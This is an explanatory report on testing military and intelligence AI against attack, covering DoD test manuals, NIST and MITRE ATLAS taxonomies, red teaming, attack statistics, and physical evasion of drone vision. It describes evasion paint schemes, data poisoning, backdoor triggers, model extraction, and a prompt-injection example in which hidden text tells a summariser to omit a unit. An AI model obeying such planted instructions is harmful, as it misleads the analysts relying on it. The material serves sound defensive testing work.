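# Operational security testing of military and intelligence AI

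## What is operational security testing, and what does it test for?

Operational security testing means attacking a military or intelligence AI system under the conditions it will be used in, to find out whether it still works and protects secret information. It borrows from the older fields of weapons testing and computer security.

Suppose an army buys a surveillance drone whose software finds vehicles in video and labels each one as a truck, tank, missile launcher or bus. The software is a model that its developer trained by running a learning algorithm over many thousands of labelled pictures. The developer then tests the model on pictures kept out of training, and it labels 95% of them correctly. That figure can be accurate and still be a poor guide to the drone's performance over a battlefield, because it is an average over pictures that nobody altered to defeat the model. An opponent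 who finds a paint scheme that makes the model label a launcher as a bus will put it on every launcher he owns. Accuracy on launchers, the vehicles that matter most, may then fall close to zero, even though the model still labels 95% of the test pictures correctly.

Testing on stored pictures can mislead even when no opponent is involved. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied AI testing for the US Air Force. One chapter of that study, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), describes a model that has no training data from freezing weather and so will not be accurate in it. Dirt on a sensor or an update to its software can also degrade results. The chapter adds that models cannot reliably detect when an input is unlike anything in their training, so the drone may give a wrong label without warning.

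### Two kinds of test, and three meanings of "secure"

Military testers have long distinguished developmental tests from operational tests. A developmental test checks whether a system meets its technical requirements while engineers are still building it. An operational test puts the complete system in the hands of its normal users, in conditions like those of its real mission. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report on the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes these as separate phases for aircraft, and a design that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing. The committee thinks this separation doesn't work for AI, because developers have to keep retraining a model as conditions change, and each retrained model needs testing again.

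Scoring the drone on held-back pictures is a developmental test. In an operational security test, an ordinary crew would fly it over vehicles that a hostile team had done its best to disguise. The held-back pictures can still expose an attack that lowers general performance below the required level, as the National Academies point out. They are much less useful for detecting an attack that does not change average performance.

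Security here means resisting an attacker, and safety means avoiding accidents. Fog and an attacker's paint can cause the same wrong label, and the National Academies' committee uses one term for both problems, "AI corruption", which it defines as deliberate or unintentional. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves out failures that occur without an adversary. The narrower usage is probably more helpful to a tester, because the two problems call for different tests. Unlike fog, an opponent adapts to the drone's weaknesses, so a security test has to include someone who looks for those weaknesses and adapts to them.

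"Operational security" (OPSEC) is also an older military term for keeping plans, movements and habits from the enemy. An AI tool that has read the plans can reveal them, so this report covers resistance to attack and also secrecy where an AI tool could leak information.

### What the attacker wants, reaches and knows

Every security test is based on a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can access and know. For the drone, one threat model might be an armoured unit that wants its launchers to pass as buses, can repaint its vehicles, and knows only which company made the drone. Another might be a foreign intelligence service with an agent inside the firm that labels the training pictures. A drone that passes a demanding test based on one of these threat models could still fail immediately against the attacker in the other.

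Vassilev and colleagues give testers a vocabulary for writing such statements. They separate predictive AI, which sorts or scores its input as the drone's software does, from generative AI, which produces text or images. They classify attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker can do and knows. An attack on availability stops users from getting timely answers, for instance through inputs that take unusually long to process. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the wrong answers that the attacker wants. An attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its training data. For generative models, they add misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's built-in limits.

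How an attack works depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data; in a stricter version, they also know its defences and design the attack around them. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and look at outputs. Anything in between is called gray-box. Testers use the same terms for their own access, which can differ from the enemy's. For example, an enemy who shoots down a drone and recovers its computer may also recover the model. They could then run stronger attacks than a test team that had only black-box access.

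Limiting attackers to black-box access protects a model less than it might seem. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques can typically evade an image classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop a white-box attack against it, and use that attack on the real target, because attacks often transfer between models.

Real attackers mostly use simpler methods than the mathematical optimisation that fills the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 attempts to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation. That was commercial crime, and a state with its own laboratories may behave differently. A sensible test plan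 would try the crude tricks first and then white-box attacks, which exist largely to show testers how bad the worst case is.

### The classes of attack

Evasion means altering an input, such as an object in view, so that a model misjudges it. In the basic form, the attacker has an image *x*, a model *f* and a wanted wrong label *t*, and looks for the smallest change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*. With white-box access, the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the model's output and adjust all the pixels to move the output toward *t*. The change can be too small for a person to notice. An attacker can't edit the pixels of a real launcher, so they need a physical pattern that works at different distances and angles and in different light, which is harder. Vassilev and colleagues cite stickers on road signs that achieved this. They also count radar, infrared and laser-ranging data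 as images, so evasion applies to those sensors as well as ordinary cameras.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model. If an intelligence agency trains a ship recogniser partly on pictures from the public internet, for example, an opponent could plant pictures there. The attacker doesn't necessarily need to change the labels, according to MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data*, so people who check that every picture is labelled correctly may find nothing wrong. The National Academies note that poisoning can also happen after deployment, when engineers retrain a model on data gathered in the field, where the enemy controls much of what the sensors see.

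A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the vehicle recogniser might perform well on everything except trucks with a certain mark on the roof, which it labels as civilian. The attacker usually has to act twice, first poisoning the training data with examples that carry the mark and later painting the mark on real trucks. Someone with access to the trained model can change its weights, the numbers set by training, instead of poisoning the data, as MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model* describes. Backdoors are hard to test for because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and the National Academies' committee judges it intractable to test every possible trigger.

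Model theft gives an attacker information about a model's design or weights. NIST calls it model extraction when the attacker does it through queries. An opponent who can send pictures to a target-recognition service might collect enough answers to build a working imitation. The theft is a loss of intellectual property, but the main military harm is probably that the opponent can then test paint schemes on the imitation, in private and for as long as he likes, before using them against the real system.

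An attacker trying to recover training data may reconstruct an example that the model learned from, or establish only that a particular example was in the training set. Even the latter can expose a secret. If the example is a satellite picture of a secret site, its presence in the training set reveals that somebody was watching the site. A language model trained on classified reports could also reveal passages of them to a user who isn't authorized to read them. Testing for these leaks overlaps with the older practice of OPSEC.

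Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an assistant that summarises captured documents for an analyst might read one containing a line, in white type on a white page, that tells the model to leave a certain unit out of the summary. The attacker only has to write something that the assistant will later read, and needs no access to the assistant or the network. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks that users type in themselves, and Vassilev and colleagues discuss it as a threat to availability, integrity and privacy.

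These classes don't include ordinary hacking, because NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding computers and networks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. That is a reasonable way to organize the literature, but a test plan based on it would miss important threats. The National Academies' committee says that traditional threats such as software flaws, insiders and weak networks often outweigh the new ones. Hacking may also be the easiest way to reach the training data.

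### MITRE's catalogue

NIST sorts attacks by their properties. Someone planning a mock attack also wants to know what attackers have actually tried and in what order. The usual reference for this is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary networks. ATLAS lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and the techniques used to achieve them. The entry on poisoned training data, for example, lists two ways in, through a compromised supplier or through an earlier break-in to the system itself. A red team can link such entries to plan a whole campaign.

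The ATLAS catalogue changes fast. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a security company's page last updated in August 2026, cites MITRE's count of 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a single project with industry that produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques (CTID is MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense). The project widened the coverage of language models and AI agents, and MITRE moved to monthly releases. The project also produced playbooks that defenders can use to rehearse an attack, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

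ATLAS includes both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams (MITRE, 2023), so an entry does not prove that an enemy has used the technique. In one case, fraud through a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system cost over $77 million. Several others, according to Vassilev and colleagues, are researchers' demonstrations against commercial malware and email filters that led to no attacks in the wild. The 2026 release lets users filter techniques by maturity, which helps them tell established threats from emerging ones. A public catalogue is unlikely to show what a foreign military can do to a targeting system.

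### Four kinds of system under test

Operational security testing covers the whole system, which consists of the model, sensors, software, network and human operators. Military and intelligence AI falls roughly into four kinds, and the likely attacks differ because the attacker gains access to each kind at a different point.

| Kind of system | Example | Where an opponent most easily reaches it |
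|---|---|---|
| Sensors and autonomy | A drone or ground vehicle that recognises objects and steers by them | The physical scene in front of the sensor |
| Image and signal analysis | Software that searches satellite pictures or radio intercepts for an analyst | The training data, and whatever the collector photographs or records |
| Language-model assistants | A chatbot that summarises reports and answers questions about them | Any document that the assistant reads |
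| Agents | A model that searches, writes code or sends email over many steps | The same documents, and the results that its tools return |

Prompt injection is more dangerous with an agent than with an assistant. If an assistant is deceived into writing a bad summary, the user may catch the error, but a deceived agent may already have sent a file by the time anyone checks.

### AI red teams and cyber red teams

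The people who carry out the attack are called the red team. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and the use of red teams in computer security to the US National Security Agency in the 1980s. A cyber red team imitates a particular kind of intruder and breaks into an organisation's systems with the organisation's permission. An AI red team is supposed to do the same to an AI system.

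In practice, AI red teaming and cyber red teaming have diverged. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) uses an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming to compare which stages of an attack each group reported. All of the AI papers described exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. However, no AI paper reported planning before an engagement, scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. Some of this difference must come from how the papers were sorted, since a paper presumably gets the label "AI red teaming" by attacking an AI model, but sorting alone can't easily explain why all four stages are missing from 99 papers. Published papers are also a poor guide to what classified teams do.

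Cyber red teams begin with written rules of engagement that set out what is in scope, which attacker they will imitate, where they must stop, and who will be told about the flaws. Sinha and colleagues find AI red teams weak on all of this. In their example of what can result from poor coordination, researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model and told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

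AI red teams have knowledge that cyber teams lack. A cyber team usually finds a specific mistake that a small change to the code will fix. Researchers have studied evasion of image classifiers for over a decade without finding a general fix, so a report that only lists the flaws is of limited use to the drone's owner. Sinha and colleagues recommend that teams treat such weaknesses as a permanent class and add protections around the model. Ordinary computing has similar weaknesses, such as the Spectre flaws in processors, but they are rare. Models can also fail in unusual situations that no one predicted, for reasons that no one can find by inspecting the model's internals, so testers need to run repeated trials under varied conditions.

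Sinha and colleagues, whose work had Defense Department funding, want the two professions to merge. Others argue that AI is fundamentally different from software, and that cybersecurity's practices would impose the wrong structure on it at a time of rapid change. They would prefer separate centres for reporting AI flaws. They have a point about disclosure, because a deadline for a patch means little if no patch exists. For testing a weapon or an intelligence tool, the case for merging looks stronger, because an attacker takes the easiest route regardless of which profession covers it. A team that spends a month testing paint patterns against a drone should first have checked whether its video link was encrypted.

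Majumdar and colleagues go further, arguing that AI red teaming looks for flaws in models and neglects the people and organisations around them. The gaps they list include insider threats and the habit of testing mostly in English, which ought to worry any agency whose sources write in Russian or Chinese. They offer no measurements of their own, and some of what they want from a red team is closer to management review than to attack. They also object to the timing, because a team that first sees a system when it is finished can't usefully ask whether the job needed AI at all, or whether the crew will be able to tell when a label is wrong.

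## How is a test of a military AI system planned and run?

In the United States, testers should start work on a system before its developer has a contract and keep checking it after crews begin to use it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the main rulebook for operational tests. It took effect that December and covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including those in secret programmes. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the Pentagon test office) issued the manual. That office oversees operational tests of major systems and has since lost much of its staff.

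The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone's vehicle recogniser does. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to reach a goal, or to generative AI, so it has no specific procedure for language-model assistants and agents. Planners must still allow for "hallucinations", even though these are a fault in generated content. The department promised to update the manual once test methods for the excluded techniques matured. It is unclear whether it has done so, but anyone planning a test can check for a later version on the department's directives website.

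Manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre for cybersecurity. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. According to the guidebook, testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively, because a small change in the input can change a model's output, the output depends in complex ways on the training data, and developers change the system so often that results from one version may not hold for the next. The guidebook recommends bringing in testers early and supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a system's properties. It treats older AI built from hand-written rules as ordinary software and leaves the problems of testing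 generative AI to later editions. The Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems that September.

A third body of guidance comes from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Its test frameworks divide the work into four areas: the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and the operational test. CDAO has also funded the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of open-source tools for testing models that classify images or find objects in them. Some of the tools simulate haze or sensor noise, and others generate evasion attacks. Because the tools are shared, programmes don't each have to write their own, and their results are easier to compare. However, the tools work on stored images, so testing the drone still requires somebody to paint a vehicle and fly the drone over it.

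### From the mission to the test plan

Testers start with the mission because it determines which errors matter. Suppose the drone's crew must find missile launchers in a border district and report each one within ten minutes. Labeling a bus as a truck has little effect on the mission, but if the model labels a launcher as a bus, the launcher may fire before anyone looks at it again.

Manual 5000.101 requires a "mission-based risk assessment" to decide how much testing a system needs and where to concentrate it. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) explains how to do one for cyber threats. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) A working group first gathers what it knows about the system and the functions essential to the mission. It adds current intelligence on the enemy's means, opportunities and motives,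 a map of the points where an attacker could reach the system, and the results of earlier tests. For AI components, the group must consider poisoned training data, poisoned model parameters and model extraction.

The group then plays through the mission as a war game. Some participants attack, others defend, and operators and design engineers sit with them. For the drone, an attacker might propose painting launchers to look like buses. An engineer might point out that the software sends the crew only vehicles it has labelled as military, so the crew would never see the mistake. The group would then rank the paint attack near the top of its list, above a theft of old video, for example. The war game should produce detailed attack scenarios, a ranking of possible weaknesses and a list of recommended tests.

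Such a ranking is limited by what the people making it can imagine. The 2026 manual partly accounts for this by saying that the assessment may inform later testing but must not limit it. Test plans must also cover both the enemy's most likely course of action and the most dangerous one, and state how freely the test team may move within the system and adapt during the test.

Testers also need access that the government has to secure in the contract. Under Manual 5000.101, test organisations work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them:

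- the training and validation data;
- the models themselves, including their architecture and trained parameters;
- the training methods and settings;
- the developer's computing environment and its records of versions;
- safety and assurance documents, software emulations and descriptions of interfaces.

The first three items give testers white-box access, which an enemy who captures a drone may also have. A vendor has commercial reasons to refuse this access, and its refusal is harder to overcome once the department depends on the product. The manual tells test organisations to help shape the contract, but it does not guarantee that every contract will contain these terms. The Department of War adds provisions for its cyber tests, including physical access to the contractor's facilities and a requirement that the contractor deal with exploitable flaws if the government rejects the system.

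### The four kinds of dataset

Manual 5000.101 divides the data for building and testing a model into four sets.

| Dataset | What it is for | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking progress and tuning settings during training | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the trained model's abilities and limits | Yes, the developer and the testers share it |
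| Independent test | Measuring performance for the operational evaluation | No |

The independent set must share no examples with the other three. It should follow existing military scenarios, such as those the department uses for defence planning, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It should also mix familiar examples with new ones. For the drone, the new examples might show launchers in snow, or a launcher model that is not in the training pictures.

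Testers withhold this set because a developer who can see a test will fit the model to it, often without meaning to. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the vehicle recogniser, each right 90% of the time, and scores them on the same 400 pictures. Chance moves each score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will score about 93% on average. The developer keeps that version and reports 93%, although it is no better than the others and would score near 90% on a fresh set of pictures.

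Withholding test data also helps detect tampering. An attacker inside a labelling firm could corrupt the shared test pictures in the same way as the training pictures, which would make the model appear accurate. An independent test set from a different source can expose this tampering, though probably not a backdoor.

Manual 5000.101 provides for a "trusted agent" who helps to develop and maintain the test data. Its wording is loose. In one passage, developers and testers share the test dataset, but in another, test organisations must withhold "the test datasets", which presumably means the independent set. A withheld set becomes less useful each time testers tell the developer which pictures the model got wrong, because this reveals part of the set. Testers therefore need new pictures. The manual provides for the independent set to grow over time, but mainly to cover more of the conditions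 in which the system will operate.

### Testing the model, then the whole system

Testers can first examine the model by itself. They usually measure accuracy, precision and recall, and they need all three because a commander who heard only the accuracy could badly misjudge the drone. Suppose the drone sees 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. The model labels 25 vehicles as launchers and is right about 15 of them. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, so four in ten of its launcher alarms are false. Its recall is 15/20, or 75%, so it misses a quarter of the launchers. If it labels everything else correctly, it has made only 15 errors, and its accuracy is 98.5%.

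Training an AI model involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different models, and a test result applies only to the model tested.

Conditions also interact, but eight types of vehicle, six distances, five kinds of weather and four times of day make 960 combinations, which is too many to fly. Manual 5000.101 suggests combinatorial testing, which covers interactions systematically. In its common pairwise form, testers choose runs so that every pair of conditions, such as snow with dusk or launcher with long range, occurs at least once. Here that takes at least 48 runs, because there are 48 pairs of vehicle and distance. This smaller set is enough only if failures come from one or two conditions at a time. That assumption is often reasonable for accidents, but an opponent can look for a combination of three conditions that the testers left out.

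The manual makes a test of the integrated system compulsory and a test of the model alone optional. This priority makes sense because good technical scores for a model or module may not correlate with operational performance, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out. Engineers may have compressed the model to fit the drone's small computer, and the compressed version can behave differently from the version tested in the laboratory. Under the manual, testers should consider this difference. Compression can also change which attacks work, so a paint pattern computed against the original model may fail against the compressed one, and a pattern that failed in the laboratory may work in the field.

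Operators are part of the integrated system, so test organisations must find out whether they can predict and interpret what it does, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. A test of the drone should use an ordinary crew with an ordinary workload, because an engineer who knows the model's weaknesses would catch errors that a tired crew would miss. The test should record how often the crew corrects a wrong label and how often it overrules a right one.

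Some conditions are too rare or dangerous to stage, so testers combine real equipment with simulators and fully computer-generated forces, a mixture the department calls "live, virtual, constructive". This method lets them repeat a scenario exactly and explore failures safely, but they first need evidence that the simulation represents the real system well. This is a serious difficulty for attack testing, because simulated paint that defeats a simulated camera shows little about real paint until somebody has compared the two.

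### The attack phase

The department puts attacks on AI under "live fire" testing, a term that comes from firing real munitions at vehicles to see what survives. Manual 5000.101 requires this testing to include "counter-AI techniques", which it doesn't define, and four attacks that it does:

- **Data poisoning** manipulates the data for training, validation or testing. A test team might add mislabelled launchers to a copy of the training data, to see whether the developer's checks catch them and what the retrained model does.
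- **Interrogation** means putting queries to the system to obtain information. The team might send the recogniser thousands of pictures and try to map where its labels change.
- **Evasion** deceives the system into an inaccurate result, as the painted launchers do.
- **Extraction** has an odd definition in the manual's glossary, which describes it as retrieving information or features from data "using AI techniques". That is a normal use of AI, and it isn't obviously an attack.

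Testers would do better to use NIST's meaning of "extraction", which is stealing a model through queries. The 2026 cyber manual does name "model extraction attacks". The definition of poisoning also has a gap, because it covers manipulated data but not an attacker who changes the model's weights directly. The 2026 manual mentions model parameters as well, but it only calls for planners to consider these attacks, whereas Manual 5000.101 requires the four it lists.

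The attack phase follows older rules for cyber testing. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E (2014), described two stages for operational tests. The first is a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, in which testers work openly with the system's owners to find its weaknesses. The second is an adversarial assessment, in which a red team attacks as an enemy would while users and defenders try to carry on with the mission. By 2023, the full sequence had six phases (CSIAC, 2023): understanding the requirements, mapping the attack surface, a cooperative and an adversarial stage during development, and then the two operational stages.

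The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) announced that a new manual would replace the six-phase scheme with a repeating cycle in which testers plan, prepare, execute, evaluate and report. DAU expected publication in spring 2024, and the manual took effect in February 2026. It covers tests during development, where testers can now combine cooperative and adversarial methods in one event, known as purple team testing. OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Handbook* (2025), from the Navy's operational test force, still includes both operational stages. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), whose procedures Manual 5000.101 applies to attacks on AI, also keeps the distinction between cooperative and adversarial tests.

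The cooperative stage carries over to AI fairly well. Testers who have the model's weights can compute the paint patterns most likely to work and trace where the training pictures came from. They should also record the drone's normal performance before attacking it, since otherwise they can't tell how much harm an attack did. The 2026 manual says this baseline may include a search for malicious code, backdoors and signs of earlier intrusion.

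In the adversarial stage, the red team would paint real vehicles and park them among ordinary ones, without telling the crew which ones were painted. The team's knowledge should match the threat model. The 2014 procedures are still useful here because they allow the findings of the cooperative stage to replace the red team's own reconnaissance when necessary. A foreign army might spend two years studying the drone, while a red team may have two weeks, so giving the team the weights is a way to make up the difference. But the result then depends on a guess about what the enemy could learn, which the report has to state.

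Testers of ordinary systems ask whether the system can prevent an attack, mitigate its effects and recover, and these questions need some adapting for AI. If the attack is a missile launcher painted to fool an image-recognition model, prevention means that the model still labels the launcher correctly. Mitigation might mean that the crew notices something wrong, or that radar data conflicts with the camera image. Recovery could mean going back to an earlier model or retraining the current one, and the time this takes matters as much as whether it works. Network defenders' usual tools are of little help here, because a painted launcher doesn't cause suspicious traffic or failed logins.

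Fixing a model's weakness to one evasion attack often doesn't protect it against others, because there is no general fix for evasion. A developer can retrain the drone's model on pictures of the paint pattern that fooled it, but retraining may change how the model labels other vehicles. The team therefore has to repeat much of the earlier testing as well as the attack that succeeded.

Under Department of War rules that also suit AI tests, test teams may not leave out a component or change the plan because they know a component will fail. They must record and explain any departure from the plan. A readiness review before the test checks the rules of engagement. If an attack could endanger people or a live mission, the team uses a cyber range, an isolated network built for such tests.

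### How many attack runs are enough?

Manual 5000.101 asks for "robust statistical analysis" but sets no number of runs. Suppose the red team makes *n* attack runs against the drone, and each has the same unknown probability *p* of deceiving it. If the runs are independent, the probability that none succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

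*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 30 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, so a drone that survives 30 attacks could still fail almost one time in ten. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is just under 1%. For *n* runs without a failure, it is approximately 3/*n*. A single failure in 30 runs raises the bound to about 15%.

Independent trials are hard to achieve. If the crew flies 300 passes over one painted launcher on a clear afternoon, it has more or less repeated a single trial, and the 1% bound means very little. Ten passes at each of 30 sites, on different days, may provide little more evidence than 30 independent passes.

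There is a worse problem, which no number of flights will solve. The bound applies to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, and an enemy doesn't draw attacks at random. Let *q*(*a*) be the share of test runs that use attack *a*, and let *f*(*a*) be the probability that attack *a* succeeds. The test puts an upper bound *B* on the average success rate:

Σ *q*(*a*) *f*(*a*) ≤ *B*

The enemy looks for the attack *a*\* that succeeds most often. Because every term in the sum is zero or more, the team learns only that *f*(*a*\*) ≤ *B*/*q*(*a*\*). Suppose the team picks at random from 1,000 paint patterns, so that *q*(*a*\*) is 0.001, and 300 clean runs give *B* = 0.01. The limit on *f*(*a*\*) is then 10. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the test gives no useful limit on how often the enemy's best attack succeeds.

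Suppose, for example, that five of the 1,000 patterns deceive the drone every time and the other 995 never do. A random pattern then deceives it 0.5% of the time on average, and there is a 22% chance that 300 random runs include none of the five. The testers would then report a failure rate below 1%, which would be correct for random patterns. But an enemy who painted every launcher with one of the five would deceive the drone every time, and he could find that pattern by practising on a stolen or imitation model. If the pattern that works isn't among the testers' 1,000, then *q*(*a*\*) is zero, and no number of random runs would find it.

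A better test separates the search for an attack from the measurement of it. The red team first looks for the most effective attack it can find, with white-box access and freedom to adapt after each attempt. It then stops changing the attack and repeats it in new runs at different sites, distances and times of day. Keeping the attack constant lets the team estimate its success rate with standard statistics. If it succeeds in 24 of 30 runs, the owner knows that it works about 80% of the time in those conditions. The team can't count results from the search, because a pattern chosen as the best of hundreds probably did well partly by luck, like the best of the developer's 20 models.

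If the search finds nothing, testers can report how many people searched, for how long, with what access and with how many queries. That is useful evidence, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate against a cleverer opponent. The manual's suggested criteria for an adequate test don't solve this problem. They include how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the operational environment, and a dataset could satisfy both without containing a competent attack.

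### The report, and monitoring after fielding

Manual 5000.101 refers testers to the Department of War's general rules for what the report should contain. The department also has a detailed list for cyber tests, which would suit the drone with few changes. Under that list, the report records the exact versions and configuration, any departures from the plan, each attack with the evidence that it worked, and the measured or estimated effect on the mission. It also records what the system prevented, what was detected and contained, and how far the system recovered. An AI report also needs to identify the trained model and describe what the attackers knew, because "the drone resisted evasion" could describe anything from an afternoon of tests with stickers to a month of attacks using the model's weights.

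Programme managers must give all current cyber test results to the official who decides on the authorization to operate, which is a formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a government network. The test team also enters the flaws in a deficiency database so that someone can later check whether the developer fixed them.

Testing continues once the drone is in service. Manual 5000.101 requires a monitoring plan and criteria for when to test again. A new sensor, a new source of data or a retrained model could be a reason to do so. Testers must help detect "data drift", where inputs in the field diverge from those the model learned from, and support safeguards such as automatic alerts and the ability to restore an earlier version. Enemy weapons and methods can change while the drone stays the same, so the Department of Defense also wants survivability evaluated again as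 they develop.

Monitoring detects changes in the weather better than it detects a careful enemy's deception. Snow alters every picture, so a drift detector will probably detect it, but twenty repainted launchers among thousands of vehicles barely change the averages. The monitor also has no correct labels to compare with, because nobody knows that a "bus" was a launcher until someone checks. A fall in launcher sightings could mean that the enemy has withdrawn its launchers or that it has disguised them successfully. To tell the difference, the unit would have to check some of the vehicles labelled as buses regularly with another sensor or a human analyst, and someone would have to budget for that before the drone entered service.

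## Can an enemy fool the vision of a drone or vehicle in the field?

An enemy can probably fool the vision of a drone or vehicle some of the time, but there seems to be no public measurement of how often this would work against a complete military system. Researchers have used stickers and printed patterns to fool vision models outdoors, and have also fooled the cameras of commercial cars. Such attacks usually work less well outdoors than on a screen. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Defense Department, is running a programme called SABER to find out how well these attacks work against military vehicles and drones.

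### Why a small change can alter a label

A vision model may tell launchers from buses by different features than a person would. Training adjusts its weights until it labels the training pictures correctly, so it may learn to use any pattern that separates the two in those pictures, including textures that no person would notice. To fool the model, an attacker only has to disturb the patterns it uses.

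Very small changes to an image can be enough to fool a drone's recogniser. Suppose the recogniser multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and labels a vehicle a launcher if the total is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01, always in the direction that lowers the total, reduces it by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.03.

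Real models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave roughly like one when the changes to their input are small. A recogniser can therefore cope well with dust and sensor noise but still fail against a deliberate change that is no larger.

### What distance, angle, light and motion do to an attack

The camera's view of a painted launcher keeps changing, and a pattern that fools the model in one view may fail in the next. Let *v* stand for everything that affects the image between the launcher and the model, such as distance, angle, light and the camera's processing. To make the model *f* give the wrong label *t* to a launcher *x* with paint *δ*, the enemy needs *f*(*v*(*x* + *δ*)) = *t* for most of the views *v* that the drone will have.

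A camera captures less detail from farther away. A flat panel of width *w* at distance *d* appears about *F* × *w*/*d* pixels wide, where *F* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *F* = 2,000, a panel one metre wide spans 40 pixels at 50 metres and four at 500 metres. At four pixels, a fine pattern blurs into a few blocks of colour. The enemy can paint larger shapes, but fewer such patterns are possible, and they may look odd to a human analyst.

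Viewing angle also distorts the pattern. A panel turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide as it does from the front. Ground vehicles often follow predictable routes, so an attacker can choose which way a pattern faces, but a drone may arrive from any direction. Sunlight, shadow and glare change the colours, and a printer can't reproduce every colour a computer can display.

Motion gives the model more chances to label an object correctly. Suppose a painted launcher fools the recogniser in 80% of video frames, and the software alerts the crew if it recognises a launcher in at least three frames. If the frames were independent, the crew would get an alert 32% of the time after ten frames and 96% of the time after thirty. Frames taken a fraction of a second apart are far from independent, so extra frames help less than this, but an attack's success rate per frame can still greatly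 overstate its success against the whole system. Combining detections across frames can also help an attacker who wants to create a false object, because the software may retain one wrong detection long after the camera has a better view.

A second sensor helps if the attack on the first doesn't affect it. Paint that changes a launcher's colour leaves its shape much the same to lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and may have little effect on its heat. If paint fools the camera 80% of the time and the thermal sensor 20% of the time, independently, it fools both only 16% of the time. The second sensor protects the drone only if the software uses both sensors to choose the label. If the software takes the label from the camera and uses the thermal image only for tracking, it will still label the launcher a "bus" whenever the paint fools the camera. Disagreement between sensors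 can also help an enemy, since a ground vehicle that stops whenever its camera and lidar conflict is easy to delay.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the solicitation for bids to join the programme, treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on the effect of attacks and leaves open whether attacks reach that bound in practice. That seems right for a particular attack that researchers designed on a screen, but not for everything an enemy could do. Laboratory studies often exclude options that an enemy has in the field, such as using large, obvious patterns, combining them with nets and decoys, or keeping the drone too far away to get a good view.

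### From road signs to commercial cars

Two studies of road signs reached different conclusions about these limits. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reported that a model correctly recognised most altered stop signs photographed from different distances and angles. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) tested stickers designed to work across many views. The stickers made a model misread a stop sign as another sign the researchers had chosen, in all of the laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

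The second study showed that changing distance and angle do not reliably protect a model. However, the researchers tested only their classifier, on video recorded outdoors, and no car steered or braked based on its output. They also had white-box access to the model.

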